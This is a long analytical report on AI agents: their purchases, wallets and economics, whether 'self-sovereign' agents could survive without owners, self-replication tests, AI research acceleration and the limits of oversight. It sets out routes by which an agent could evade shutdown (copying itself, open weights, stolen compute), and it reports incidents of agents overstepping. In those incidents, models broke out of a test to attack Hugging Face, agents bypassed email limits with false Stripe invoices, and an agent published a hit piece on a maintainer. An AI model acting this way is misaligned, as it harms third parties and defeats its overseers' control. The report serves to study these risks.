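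### What do agents buy for shoppers?

An AI system can send a shopper to a shop's website, help the shopper choose, or complete the purchase. An agent spends money only in the last case, but the most impressive figures come from the other two. For example, Visa (2026) cites Adobe's 2025 finding that traffic from generative AI to US online shops had risen by 4,700%. This figure is for visits, and such a steep rise usually starts from a very small base.

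In December 2025, Visa (2025) announced that nearly half of consumers were using AI to discover products and that agents had completed "hundreds" of purchases with its partners. Visa presented the purchases as a milestone and predicted that 2025 would be the last year in which consumers shopped and checked out alone.

OpenAI launched checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and closed it within six months, according to *Agentic Commerce* (2026) by the investment firm Activant Capital. OpenAI went back to helping people find products and sending them to the retailer's website to pay. According to Forrester, Walmart had told Wired that conversion rates were three times lower for items sold inside the chat than for those that required a click to its own site. Activant concluded in June 2026 that agents mainly recommend products and seldom buy them.

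Trust is one likely reason. In a survey that Visa (2026) published in September, only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61% would trust Visa to handle an agent's payments. Visa has a commercial interest in the second result.

Outsiders can count payments on a blockchain, but not card purchases by agents. Visa's figure of "hundreds" is a year old, and the number could be many times higher now. An agent's average card purchase is also probably much larger than 5.5 cents. At $50 each, about 13,000 purchases a month would match the money that Jin and colleagues found passing through x402 on Base. Card purchases by agents could therefore already exceed x402 payments in value without anyone outside the card networks knowing.

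Forecasts are far larger than current activity. McKinsey estimates that agentic commerce could "orchestrate" up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030, and $3–5 trillion worldwide. If "orchestrate" includes sales in which an agent only chose the product, the forecast could come true even if people still made the payments themselves. Artemis' *Machine Economy 2030* describes a future with billions of machine payments a day. x402 payments on Base averaged 388,000 a day in July, so even one billion a day would be more than 2,500 times as many. Both forecasts depend on changes in how people delegate spending that haven't yet shown up in the data.

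### Does an agent need money of its own?

Some writers think agents will need wallets because cards are too slow and clumsy for them. The newsletter Fintech Brain Food gives the example of an agent that starts many sub-agents. With cards, the main agent has to make every purchase for them or pay about $5 for each new virtual card. With stablecoins, it can create as many wallets as it needs and give each its own spending rules. Jin and colleagues argue that a truly independent agent must be able to earn revenue as well as pay for what it uses.

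Even a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a case for cards. Its *Agentic commerce won't kill cards, but it will open a gap* points out that cards also provide credit, fraud protection and a way to get money back. If an agent books a hotel room that looks nothing like the listing, a cardholder can dispute the charge, while someone who paid in stablecoins has probably lost the money.

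Whose money an agent spends matters more here than how it pays. In August 2026, the finance company Ramp gave its business customers access to x402 wallets from which agents spend company budgets, according to Solana Compass. Ling and colleagues note that wallet providers commonly fund many agents' wallets from a single account. Agents with such wallets can sign payments, but they are still spending money delegated to them.

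If the manager puts $50 in a wallet and someone tricks the agent into spending it, the manager can lose at most $50 but probably can't get it back. With a card token that has a $200 limit, the manager could lose more but may be able to recover the money.

The two routes are also merging. MPP can settle payments through cards as well as stablecoins, and in June 2026 Mastercard announced a system for small stablecoin payments within its own network, according to Blockhead (2026). A principal can therefore have cheap, fast payments without giving the agent any money to keep. Speed and low fees are good reasons to give some agents a wallet, but not to let them keep what they earn, because an agent needs its own money only if it has no principal to pay its bills.

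## Could an agent support itself without an owner?

An agent without an owner would have to earn enough to pay for its computing and everything else it needs. The agent that sold best in Andon Labs' December trial would have run out of money in about 16 days. An agent that earned enough would still depend on whoever controls the machine it runs on.

### What such an agent would need

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts without needing people to take part. Such an agent has four properties:

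- *Operational independence.* It works without a person overseeing it in real time.
- *Resource autonomy.* It obtains and spends enough money or computing to do without a fixed human sponsor.
- *Persistence*, in their strong sense. It can move or copy itself between providers.
- *Adaptive capability.* It can change its methods and tools when conditions change.

They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages.

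| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools through a sponsor's accounts | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
| 2 | Covers its costs from money it controls | Its host or account provider cuts it off |
| 3 | Starts copies elsewhere and passes on its keys and memory | Others shut down copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Also tests and installs changes to its own code and methods | No single party can |

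Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue an objective their developer chose, such as making money. Even at Level 4, the agent changes only how it pursues that objective.

The paper identifies several technical gaps. Agents rarely completed freelance projects to a professional standard, and the highest success rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Few tests measured costs as well as revenue. Over long jobs, small early errors spread into later work. When an agent changes its own memory, instructions or methods, it can break things that used to work.

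The first gap has narrowed a great deal, since the best score on that index is now 41%. MMM-Bench partly fills the second, though it leaves out computing costs. Self-modification matters more the longer an agent has to operate without help, but there is much less evidence of progress on it.

Developers have already built partial versions of such an agent. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. In Spore.fun, agents with wallets reproduce and compete with one another. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents have a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins, so a change in one platform's rules can ruin them.

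### The survival condition

A self-funding agent lasts only if its revenue at least covers its costs. Qu and colleagues count the costs of running the model, outside tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. Their formula has no separate terms for marketing or paid human help, both of which a real business may need. With those added, the condition over any given period is

R ≥ C_model + C_tools + C_hosting + C_fees + C_retries + C_marketing + C_people

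where R is expected revenue.

Claude Fable 5.2, which sold the most in MMM-Bench, ran five businesses for 77 hours, or 3.2 days. By Faisal's figures, it took in $697.91 in total and lost an average of $203 per business. On average, each business took in about $44 a day and spent about $107, a loss of $63 a day. At that rate, its starting $1,000 would last about 16 days. It might last somewhat longer, because the spending included one-off start-up costs.

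Andon Labs didn't publish its computing costs, but two other figures give a rough range. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents each used about $400 of computing in up to 72 hours, or at least $133 a day. Qu and colleagues cite a much cheaper model, MiniMax M2.5, which its maker says costs about $1 an hour to run, or $24 a day.

| Computing cost per day | Total cost per day | Loss per day | $1,000 lasts | Revenue needed to break even | Or cut needed in other costs |
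|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $107 | $63 | 16 days | 2.5 times as much | 59% |
| $24 | $131 | $87 | 11 days | 3 times as much | 82% |
| $133 | $240 | $196 | 5 days | 5.5 times as much | No cut is enough |

In the last row, computing alone costs three times what the business takes in. The estimate for the cheap model may be too optimistic, since that model might not sell as well as Fable did.

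Fable spent about $156 for every sale and received about $63, so buying more adverts at the same rate would have made it lose money faster. To break even, it has to sell to a larger share of the people who click, charge more or pay less per click. If 4% of its visitors had bought something, as is typical for businesses run by people, it would have taken in about $102 a day. It could then have covered its costs, including $24 a day for computing, by raising prices 28%, provided customers still bought.

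Fable's building-report business came closer. Before computing costs, it got back 70 cents of every dollar it spent and needed 42% more revenue to break even. With the cheap model's computing costs included, it needed 67% more. But it made only four sales, and it was picked out afterwards as the best of 15 businesses.

An agent might not need to advertise if it works through a platform that already has an audience. Qu and colleagues mention a developer who reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Computing at a dollar an hour costs $168 a week, so an agent running at that rate would have made a small profit. But this is one developer's report of a single week, and a platform can close an agent's account for automated posting.

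Qu and colleagues argue that an agent would only need to be profitable in one narrow line of work or during occasional good periods. That makes the condition easier to meet than it appears from the MMM-Bench averages.

Breaking even on average isn't enough, however. An owner can put in more money after a bad month, but an agent without one has to stop when it can no longer pay. Suppose its daily results vary independently around an average surplus of m dollars, with a standard deviation of s. Its chance of eventually going broke from a starting balance B is then roughly

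e^(−2mB/s²)

A hypothetical agent that starts with $1,000 and earns an average surplus of $10 a day, with a daily standard deviation of $100, has about a 14% chance of eventually going broke. If the average surplus is $5 a day, the chance is 37%. If the agent only breaks even on average, it is certain to go broke eventually.

An agent can also last a long time without earning anything if it does very little. If it rarely calls a model and its server costs $10 a month, $1,000 will keep it running for more than eight years. A windfall can also keep an agent running. Qu and colleagues cite a BBC article that called Truth Terminal a crypto millionaire. With $1 million, an agent could lose $196 a day for about 14 years. Business failure is therefore not a reliable way to stop an agent that somebody has funded generously or that costs almost nothing to run.

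### Doing business without a legal identity

Andon Labs provided the bank accounts and card payments for MMM-Bench's agents, and an ownerless agent would lack that help. Banks generally want to know which person or company is behind an account, and current law doesn't treat an agent as either.

According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others referred to a person. But it was also the model that made up birth dates for sign-up forms, and an agent without an owner would have no real birth date to enter.

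Qu and colleagues' solution is for the agent to pay for everything in cryptocurrency, which some sellers of model access and cloud computing already accept. This helps the agent spend money more than it helps it earn money. A family ordering funeral programmes expects to pay by card, so an agent that accepts only cryptocurrency would lose most of the customers Fable found.

An agent without an owner could pay someone to open accounts for it in their own name. Platforms such as RentaHuman already let agents hire people for physical tasks. But the account holder could close the account or keep the money. That would give them much of an owner's power over the agent, which would also have to pay them.

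### Paying automatically is not the same as being hard to shut down

Some companies that build wallets for agents say a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this a misconception. It distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on perception and learning instead of fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", or resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, since it only lets software make payments without a person approving each one, which ordinary financial systems can do too.

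Suppose the paper agent has $50,000 in a wallet and runs on one rented server. If the hosting company closes the account, the agent stops, perhaps halfway through an order. The money is still on the blockchain, but no program is running to spend it.

Blockchain payments can be harder to block than bank payments, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge, but the issuer of a stablecoin such as USDC can still freeze the tokens at a particular address. Theft is another danger, and an agent without an owner has nobody to notice missing money. Allen and colleagues describe research in which small changes to the stored memory of agents that manage cryptocurrency could lead them to make unauthorised payments.

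Most capable agents also depend on a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which can stop serving them. An agent can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It would give up some ability, but perhaps not for long. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The agent would still need a machine to run on.

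### Would decentralised hosting protect an agent?

Some networks let people rent out their own hardware, including the chips that run AI models, so an agent on such a network doesn't depend on a large cloud company. Allen and colleagues think small jobs, such as running a model, are likely to be cheaper there than with the big providers, so cost may not be much of an obstacle. However, nobody has compared the costs systematically.

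But every machine on the network has an owner who can unplug it. Special hardware can hide a program's data from that owner, but without further protection, the owner can still interrupt the program and restore it to an earlier state, erasing whatever the agent has added to its memory since.

To survive this, an agent needs copies on several machines. For Level 3, Qu and colleagues require that new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. Each copy also costs money to run, so the survival condition applies again. Ten copies of a business that loses $63 a day would use up a shared $1,000 in less than two days. Copying therefore helps only an agent that makes money, has large reserves or costs almost nothing to run.

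Qu and colleagues conclude that control by cloud companies and governments will affect how common self-sovereign agents are, but can't prevent them. This is plausible for a small program running unnoticed on a few machines, but less so for a business, which customers have to be able to find. Anyone who wants to stop the business can target its website, adverts or payment accounts. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say that researchers have yet to establish which of these threats are realistic.

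### Could an agent live on stolen resources?

An agent that stole computing power wouldn't have to earn enough to pay for it, but it would have to avoid discovery. Victims have a strong reason to remove an intruder, while a hosting company has little reason to remove a paying customer. Qu and colleagues point to botnets, networks of hijacked computers, as a precedent for software that is hard to eliminate. But criminals run and repair botnets, and an ownerless agent would have to do that work itself.

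AISI's RepliBench tests some of the abilities an agent would need to copy itself and keep running, whether it paid for its computing or stole it. In spring 2025, AISI tested seven models and found that none could do everything this requires. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models were best at obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines, which an agent would need to do to stay independent.

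RepliBench's latest published results come from the third quarter of 2025, so they predate every model in the December business trial. Today's models may well do better at the steps that were hard then. But AISI warns that its tests are simplified and that passing them doesn't guarantee success in the real world, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row unnoticed. At the time of the report, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

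Agents left their test environments in several incidents in 2026. In one incident, which lasted days, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The episode is good evidence that agents can act where nobody intended them to, and that a victim may not know whom to ask to stop them. It is much weaker evidence of lasting independence, because a model in a company's test normally runs on computing that the company supplies and doesn't have to pay for it.

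The agent also had not abandoned its assignment. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). An agent that can't support itself for a month can still do serious harm in a few days.

### When nobody uses the off switch

Allen and colleagues show that somebody can usually stop an agent that has a wallet, but that person or company may not do so. A hosting company may never look at what a paying customer runs. The person who set up the agent may have forgotten about it or may want it to keep running.

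Profit is one reason for a developer to let an agent run. Qu and colleagues describe agents that pass part of their surplus to the developer, and an arrangement in which all copies of an agent share a wallet that the developer controls. They expect both to appear before fully independent agents, because the developer gets paid. A developer with a shared wallet could stop the copies by withdrawing the money, but would also lose the income.

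Other developers might release an agent as an experiment, with its own wallet and nothing that reliably identifies who built it. Qu and colleagues compare this to the early days of Bitcoin. They doubt that legal liability would deter everyone, particularly people who act anonymously or out of ideology.

In the near term, an agent that someone could stop but doesn't is more likely than one that nobody can stop. The first kind needs only low running costs or someone willing to cover its losses. It doesn't need to copy itself, rewrite its own code or hide.

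Bottleneck Labs' trial of seven models suggests what might happen if an agent had no operator to stop it. Qwen 3.8 got around its email limits by sending false invoices through Stripe, which emailed them to the recipients, and Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale. Bottleneck Labs halted Qwen's run after seeing complaints from recipients, and halted Grok's as soon as it learned of the problem. Without an owner, the agents would eventually have run out of money, because the only income among the seven was $5 that Grok had paid itself. Until then, recipients would have had to persuade Stripe, an email provider or a hosting company to act, and each could see only part of what the agent was doing.

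## Will agents become more numerous and more independent?

The number of agents will almost certainly keep growing, because companies are adding computing capacity quickly and a given level of ability costs less every year. Whether people will supervise agents less, or let them spend more money, depends on things that change more slowly, such as how often agents fail and how long it takes to check their work. Faster AI research could remove some of these obstacles.

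### How many agents could the chips run?

Epoch AI estimates how many agents could run at once on all the AI chips sold so far. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

The two rates differ because an agent's prompt gets longer as it works, so a chip's memory matters as well as its speed. Epoch's index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 more, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of the older H200. But when Epoch checked its index against an actual model, Kimi K3, a GB300 handled only about half the calculated load. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the world can run half as many agents as the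 index implies, but the growth rate is unchanged.

That rate will probably fall. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in the total should slow towards 3.3-fold a year unless sales speed up. Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, a much smaller gain than the last one. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the raw computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

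Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Running day and night, the agents on the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

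In this estimate, an agent is a session that never stops. The same chips could instead run many more short-lived agents. The capacity for one non-stop session could handle about 1,900 turns a day at 45 seconds each, the typical length in Claude Code. More chips therefore make more agents likely, but they are not evidence that each agent will last longer.

Customers may not want this much work from agents. If a fifth of the capacity served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. Li and Bye expect leading developers' annual revenue to reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing at its recent rate. Prices would have to fall a long way, or many chips would have to be used for something else.

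For now, a shortage of compute looks like the bigger problem. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner as saying that heavy use has already led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access at times.

### Falling prices and new investment

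Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model with a fixed level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief* (8 October 2026) that no earlier transformative technology got cheaper so quickly. Part of the fall comes from better chips, so multiplying it by the growth in hardware would count the chip improvements twice.

Cheaper models help most with simple work that runs constantly. An agent that sorts an inbox every half hour needs only a cheaper version of this year's best model. Lower prices help much less with running a business. In the previous section, a cheap model cost $24 a day to run, while Claude Fable 5.2's businesses lost $63 a day before computing costs. A ninefold price cut would reduce the $24 to under $3, but a business with the same results would still lose about $66 a day.

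Investors are also funding services designed for agents. Four start-ups raised $515 million in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026). One of them, the search company Exa, handles two billion requests a month. Better search and messaging tools should remove some of the practical obstacles agents meet online.

Revenue is better evidence of demand than investment is. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early figures for 2026 implied eightfold growth over the year. These totals include revenue from ordinary chatbots, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth came from agents.

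### Is AI speeding up its own development?

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. It concluded that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. If AI is causing the speedup and the effect grows, agents could overcome their current weaknesses much sooner than past trends suggest.

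METR's main public evidence of faster AI progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models, including several it has not released, gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is less certain in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these findings at length.

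METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

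Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours says the best objection to the 1.9 figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. He points out that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump cuts the speed-up to about 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. That figure may be lower because Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals.

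The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Outsiders can't assess METR's other reasons because of Anthropic's redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

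Progress that once took two years would take about 13 months at 1.9 times the old speed and 17 months at 1.4. For predicting when agents will be able to do a particular job, this four-month difference matters less than whether the speed-up applies to that job at all. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's own warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a separate analysis of progress since 2024, gives a similar warning about tasks that are harder to verify.

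### The cost of checking an agent's work

An agent saves its user time only if it succeeds often enough to make up for the checking. Suppose a task would take a person h hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and explaining the task and checking the result takes c hours. If the user has to redo every failed task from scratch, delegation saves time on average when

c < p × h

Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. A user could therefore spend up to about 83 minutes on instructions and checks for a three-hour task without losing time overall, up from about 41 minutes, so many more tasks are worth delegating.

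Checking still limits how many agents one person can supervise. Someone who takes half an hour to check each result can keep only one agent busy if the agent also takes half an hour to produce it. OpenAI's researchers run many more, partly because tests can check much of their code. Lawyers and marketing managers have fewer such tests, so the number of agents they can use will grow more slowly unless they accept more unchecked work.

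Mistakes can also do harm beyond the time lost redoing the work. Firms have reason for caution after agents broke out of tests and attacked real companies in 2026, and after security worries led China to restrict OpenClaw at banks and state agencies. A firm that has to compensate customers for an agent's errors will want to review the agent's actions before they take effect. Gartner expects slower adoption in finance and health care, where regulation is strict.

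Strict limits on agents can backfire, however. Gartner warns that employees who can't use approved agents will probably turn to unapproved ones, which their employer can't see. A ban could leave a company with fewer agents overall but more unsupervised ones.

### The case for fast change and the case for slow change

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The best argument for such short timelines is that agents are strongest at writing code and running experiments, which are also much of the work of building better models. If each new model does more of this work, the next one arrives sooner. Agents' poor judgement might then last only a few more generations of models, which could follow one another within months.

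METR's findings strengthen this case. In *AI 2027*, a similar speed-up doesn't happen until early 2027, so Anthropic may be a few months ahead of the scenario. METR also found no clear shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next year, though its view of these limits changed several times during the study. Rodriguez reports that Shlegeris now sees about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year.

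Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and take seriously the prospect of automated research. But they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to test drugs. Similarly, a company that wants agents to handle its purchasing has to decide who may approve what, connect old accounting systems and retrain staff, and a more capable model does only some of that work.

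They also doubt that success on easily checked tasks carries over to open-ended ones. When they first tested agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that large economic effects will take decades, because new methods, useful products and widespread adoption each develop at their own speed. It also predicts that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. On this view, the number of agents could grow enormously while most stayed under supervision.

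The case for slow change is weakest for agents that people can adopt without an organisation, such as OpenClaw, which anyone can install at home. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue also suggests that basic use will take less than "decades" to spread, though reorganising whole industries may take that long.

The case for fast change is strongest inside AI companies. They want to automate their own research, they pay less than list price for computing, and they can test much of the work automatically. But people still direct the research there, and Naam's point about slow gains in reliability counts against *AI 2027* as well as METR's trend. A bank has fewer automatic tests than OpenAI and more to lose from an error. Agents could therefore become much more independent in AI companies years before they do in most other workplaces.

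### When companies hold models back

AI companies could also slow the spread of agents by delaying or withholding models. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

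Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for an upgrade.

In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is shorter than the 3.6 months METR's time horizon has recently taken to double, so a single wait would do little to slow the trend. Waiting before every new generation would cause a longer total delay.

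A longer delay is possible. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones internal. Anthropic had planned to tighten its security and monitoring by the time two years of progress took only one, and it has said in a stock-market filing that it has reached that point.

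If AI companies withheld new models, they would limit the abilities of the public's agents more than the number of them, because people could still run any number of agents on the models already on sale. The most capable agents could also end up working inside the companies, where outsiders find them hardest to observe.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate what models can do and overestimate how soon people will let them act alone. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. Cotra's forecast of time horizons, discussed earlier, was also too low. But Visa predicted the end of shopping alone far too early.

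*AI 2027* has a mixed record. It predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, in the summer of 2025. The actual score was about 75%, according to a forum discussion under *tdko's shortform*. A year later, AI research at Anthropic seems to be speeding up ahead of the scenario's schedule. Neither result alone is a good reason to accept or dismiss the whole scenario.

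| Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench | Summer 2025 | Too high, at about 75% |
| Visa: last year of shopping and paying alone | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Greenblatt: speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 | 2026 | Probably too low |
| *AI 2027*: AI research about twice as fast | Early 2027 | Possibly reached early, at one company |
| Gartner: over 40% of agent projects cancelled | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
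| Gartner: up to 150,000 agents per large company | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Zuckerberg: billions of people with personal agents | 2031 | Not yet due |

Gartner made its cancellation forecast in June 2025, citing rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. The forecast could come true even if the number of agents rises sharply, since a company can cancel four projects and expand the other six.

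In May 2026, Gartner predicted that a large company might have as many as 150,000 agents by 2028, up from about 15 in 2025. That would be a 10,000-fold rise, or about 22-fold a year, far faster than computing capacity is growing. If every Fortune 500 company reached the top figure, together they would have 75 million agents. The forecast is plausible only if most agents are small assistants that sit idle until someone needs them. Gartner expects people to stay involved over the next two years.

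Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July that billions of people were extremely likely to have a personal agent working around the clock within five years, according to tportal's *Mark Zuckerberg želi milijarde AI agenata*. He was defending heavy spending on AI, and Meta's free cash flow had just fallen 91% in a year. But more than a million businesses had adopted Meta's business agents, which gives the forecast some support.

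### More agents, longer lives and more money

The first claim, that there will be more agents, is the safest. Agents can already do some useful work, prices are falling, and capacity is growing several-fold a year, so the claim doesn't depend on superintelligence or even on much better models. A long chip shortage would slow the growth, and a collapse in demand could stop it, but neither seems likely to reverse it for long.

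The second claim is that agents will run for longer and need less supervision. They will likely run for longer, because the software exists and a timer is very easy to add. Supervision will probably fall first in programming and AI research, where automatic tests can replace some human checks. Elsewhere, people may give an agent a standing task for months but still approve anything important, which would make the agent persistent but not very independent.

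Agents that nobody supervises could become more common even if most owners are careful. If one agent in a thousand keeps running after its owner has forgotten about it, there would be 1,000 neglected agents among a million in use, and 100,000 among 100 million. Many of them could be unapproved agents that employees didn't switch off before leaving a company.

The third claim, that agents will control more money, has the least support. Better chips don't make shoppers trust an agent with a payment card, and stablecoin payments have so far been tiny. Companies are most likely to change this, because they already give employees budgets and can do the same for agents, starting with small purchases where approval costs more than a mistake would. An agent that keeps its own earnings would also need a profitable business, and none of the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' December trial made a profit.

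## Which assumptions behind current oversight fail when agents persist and trade?

Oversight of AI mostly means testing a system before release, then relying on people to check what it does and answer for it. This approach rests on five assumptions that hold well for a chatbot, fairly well for a closely watched agent, and much less well for an agent that runs unattended for days or spends money.

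Most of these assumptions failed in an incident in February 2026. An OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then looked into Shambaugh's background and published a 1,100-word attack on its blog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reading the post. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

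### A system can be assessed once, before release

Testers examine a system as it is at release. An agent with memory keeps changing afterward, because its notes become part of later prompts. The agent MJ Rathbun could edit the text file that set its personality, and its operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, warns that a malicious instruction in an agent's memory can affect session after session. An agent's behaviour can also get worse as it reuses its own earlier outputs. Similarly, in the experiments in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most of the models did extremely well on tests with a single question and answer, but many could drift from their goals during long tasks.

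An agent's behavior depends as much on its surroundings as on its memory. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Project Vend's improved shopkeeper agent lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Tests in Anthropic's offices could not have covered what a newsroom of journalists would ask for.

Testing before release still works for dangers that come from the model alone, such as knowing how to write malicious code. It also works reasonably well for an agent that starts each job with a fresh prompt and the same few tools. But if an agent keeps its notes for months, somebody has to decide when it has changed enough to need testing again. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls gradual drift the hardest case.

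### A person stands between its output and the world

Someone usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent can act without that check. When an agent called MJ Rathbun told its operator about a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator could have insisted on approving every action, but that gets expensive with many agents. Suppose a company runs 500 agents that each take 400 actions a day, and a person needs 20 seconds to approve one action. Approving all 200,000 actions would take about 1,111 hours of work a day. The company would need about 139 full-time reviewers, more than one for every four agents.

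If one action in 10,000 is harmful, there would be 20 harmful actions a day. Each reviewer would review 1,440 actions a day and come across a harmful one about every seven working days. Few people could stay alert under those conditions.

The company could instead use an automatic filter that sends 1% of actions to a person. Checking those 2,000 actions takes about 11 hours, the work of 1.4 reviewers. If the filter catches 90% of harmful actions, two a day still pass without anyone seeing them.

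| Illustrative policy | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions that pass per day |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything, reviewers miss nothing | 139 | 0 |
| Approve everything, reviewers miss 1 harmful action in 10 | 139 | 2 |
| Review the flagged 1%, reviewers miss nothing | 1.4 | 2 |
| Review the flagged 1%, reviewers miss 1 harmful action in 3 | 1.4 | 8 |

The arrangements in the second and third rows let through the same amount of harm, although one needs a hundred times the staff. A good filter can therefore be as safe as tired people who approve everything. But two harmful actions a day add up to over 700 a year, which may be tolerable if they are orders for the wrong paper but probably isn't if they are payments to a fraudster. The World Economic Forum recommends keeping human approval for tasks with serious consequences, where 20 seconds of someone's time is also most useful.

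People still stand between most agents and the world, judging by Anthropic's sample of tool calls, though experienced users approve fewer steps in advance.

### Someone identifiable is running it

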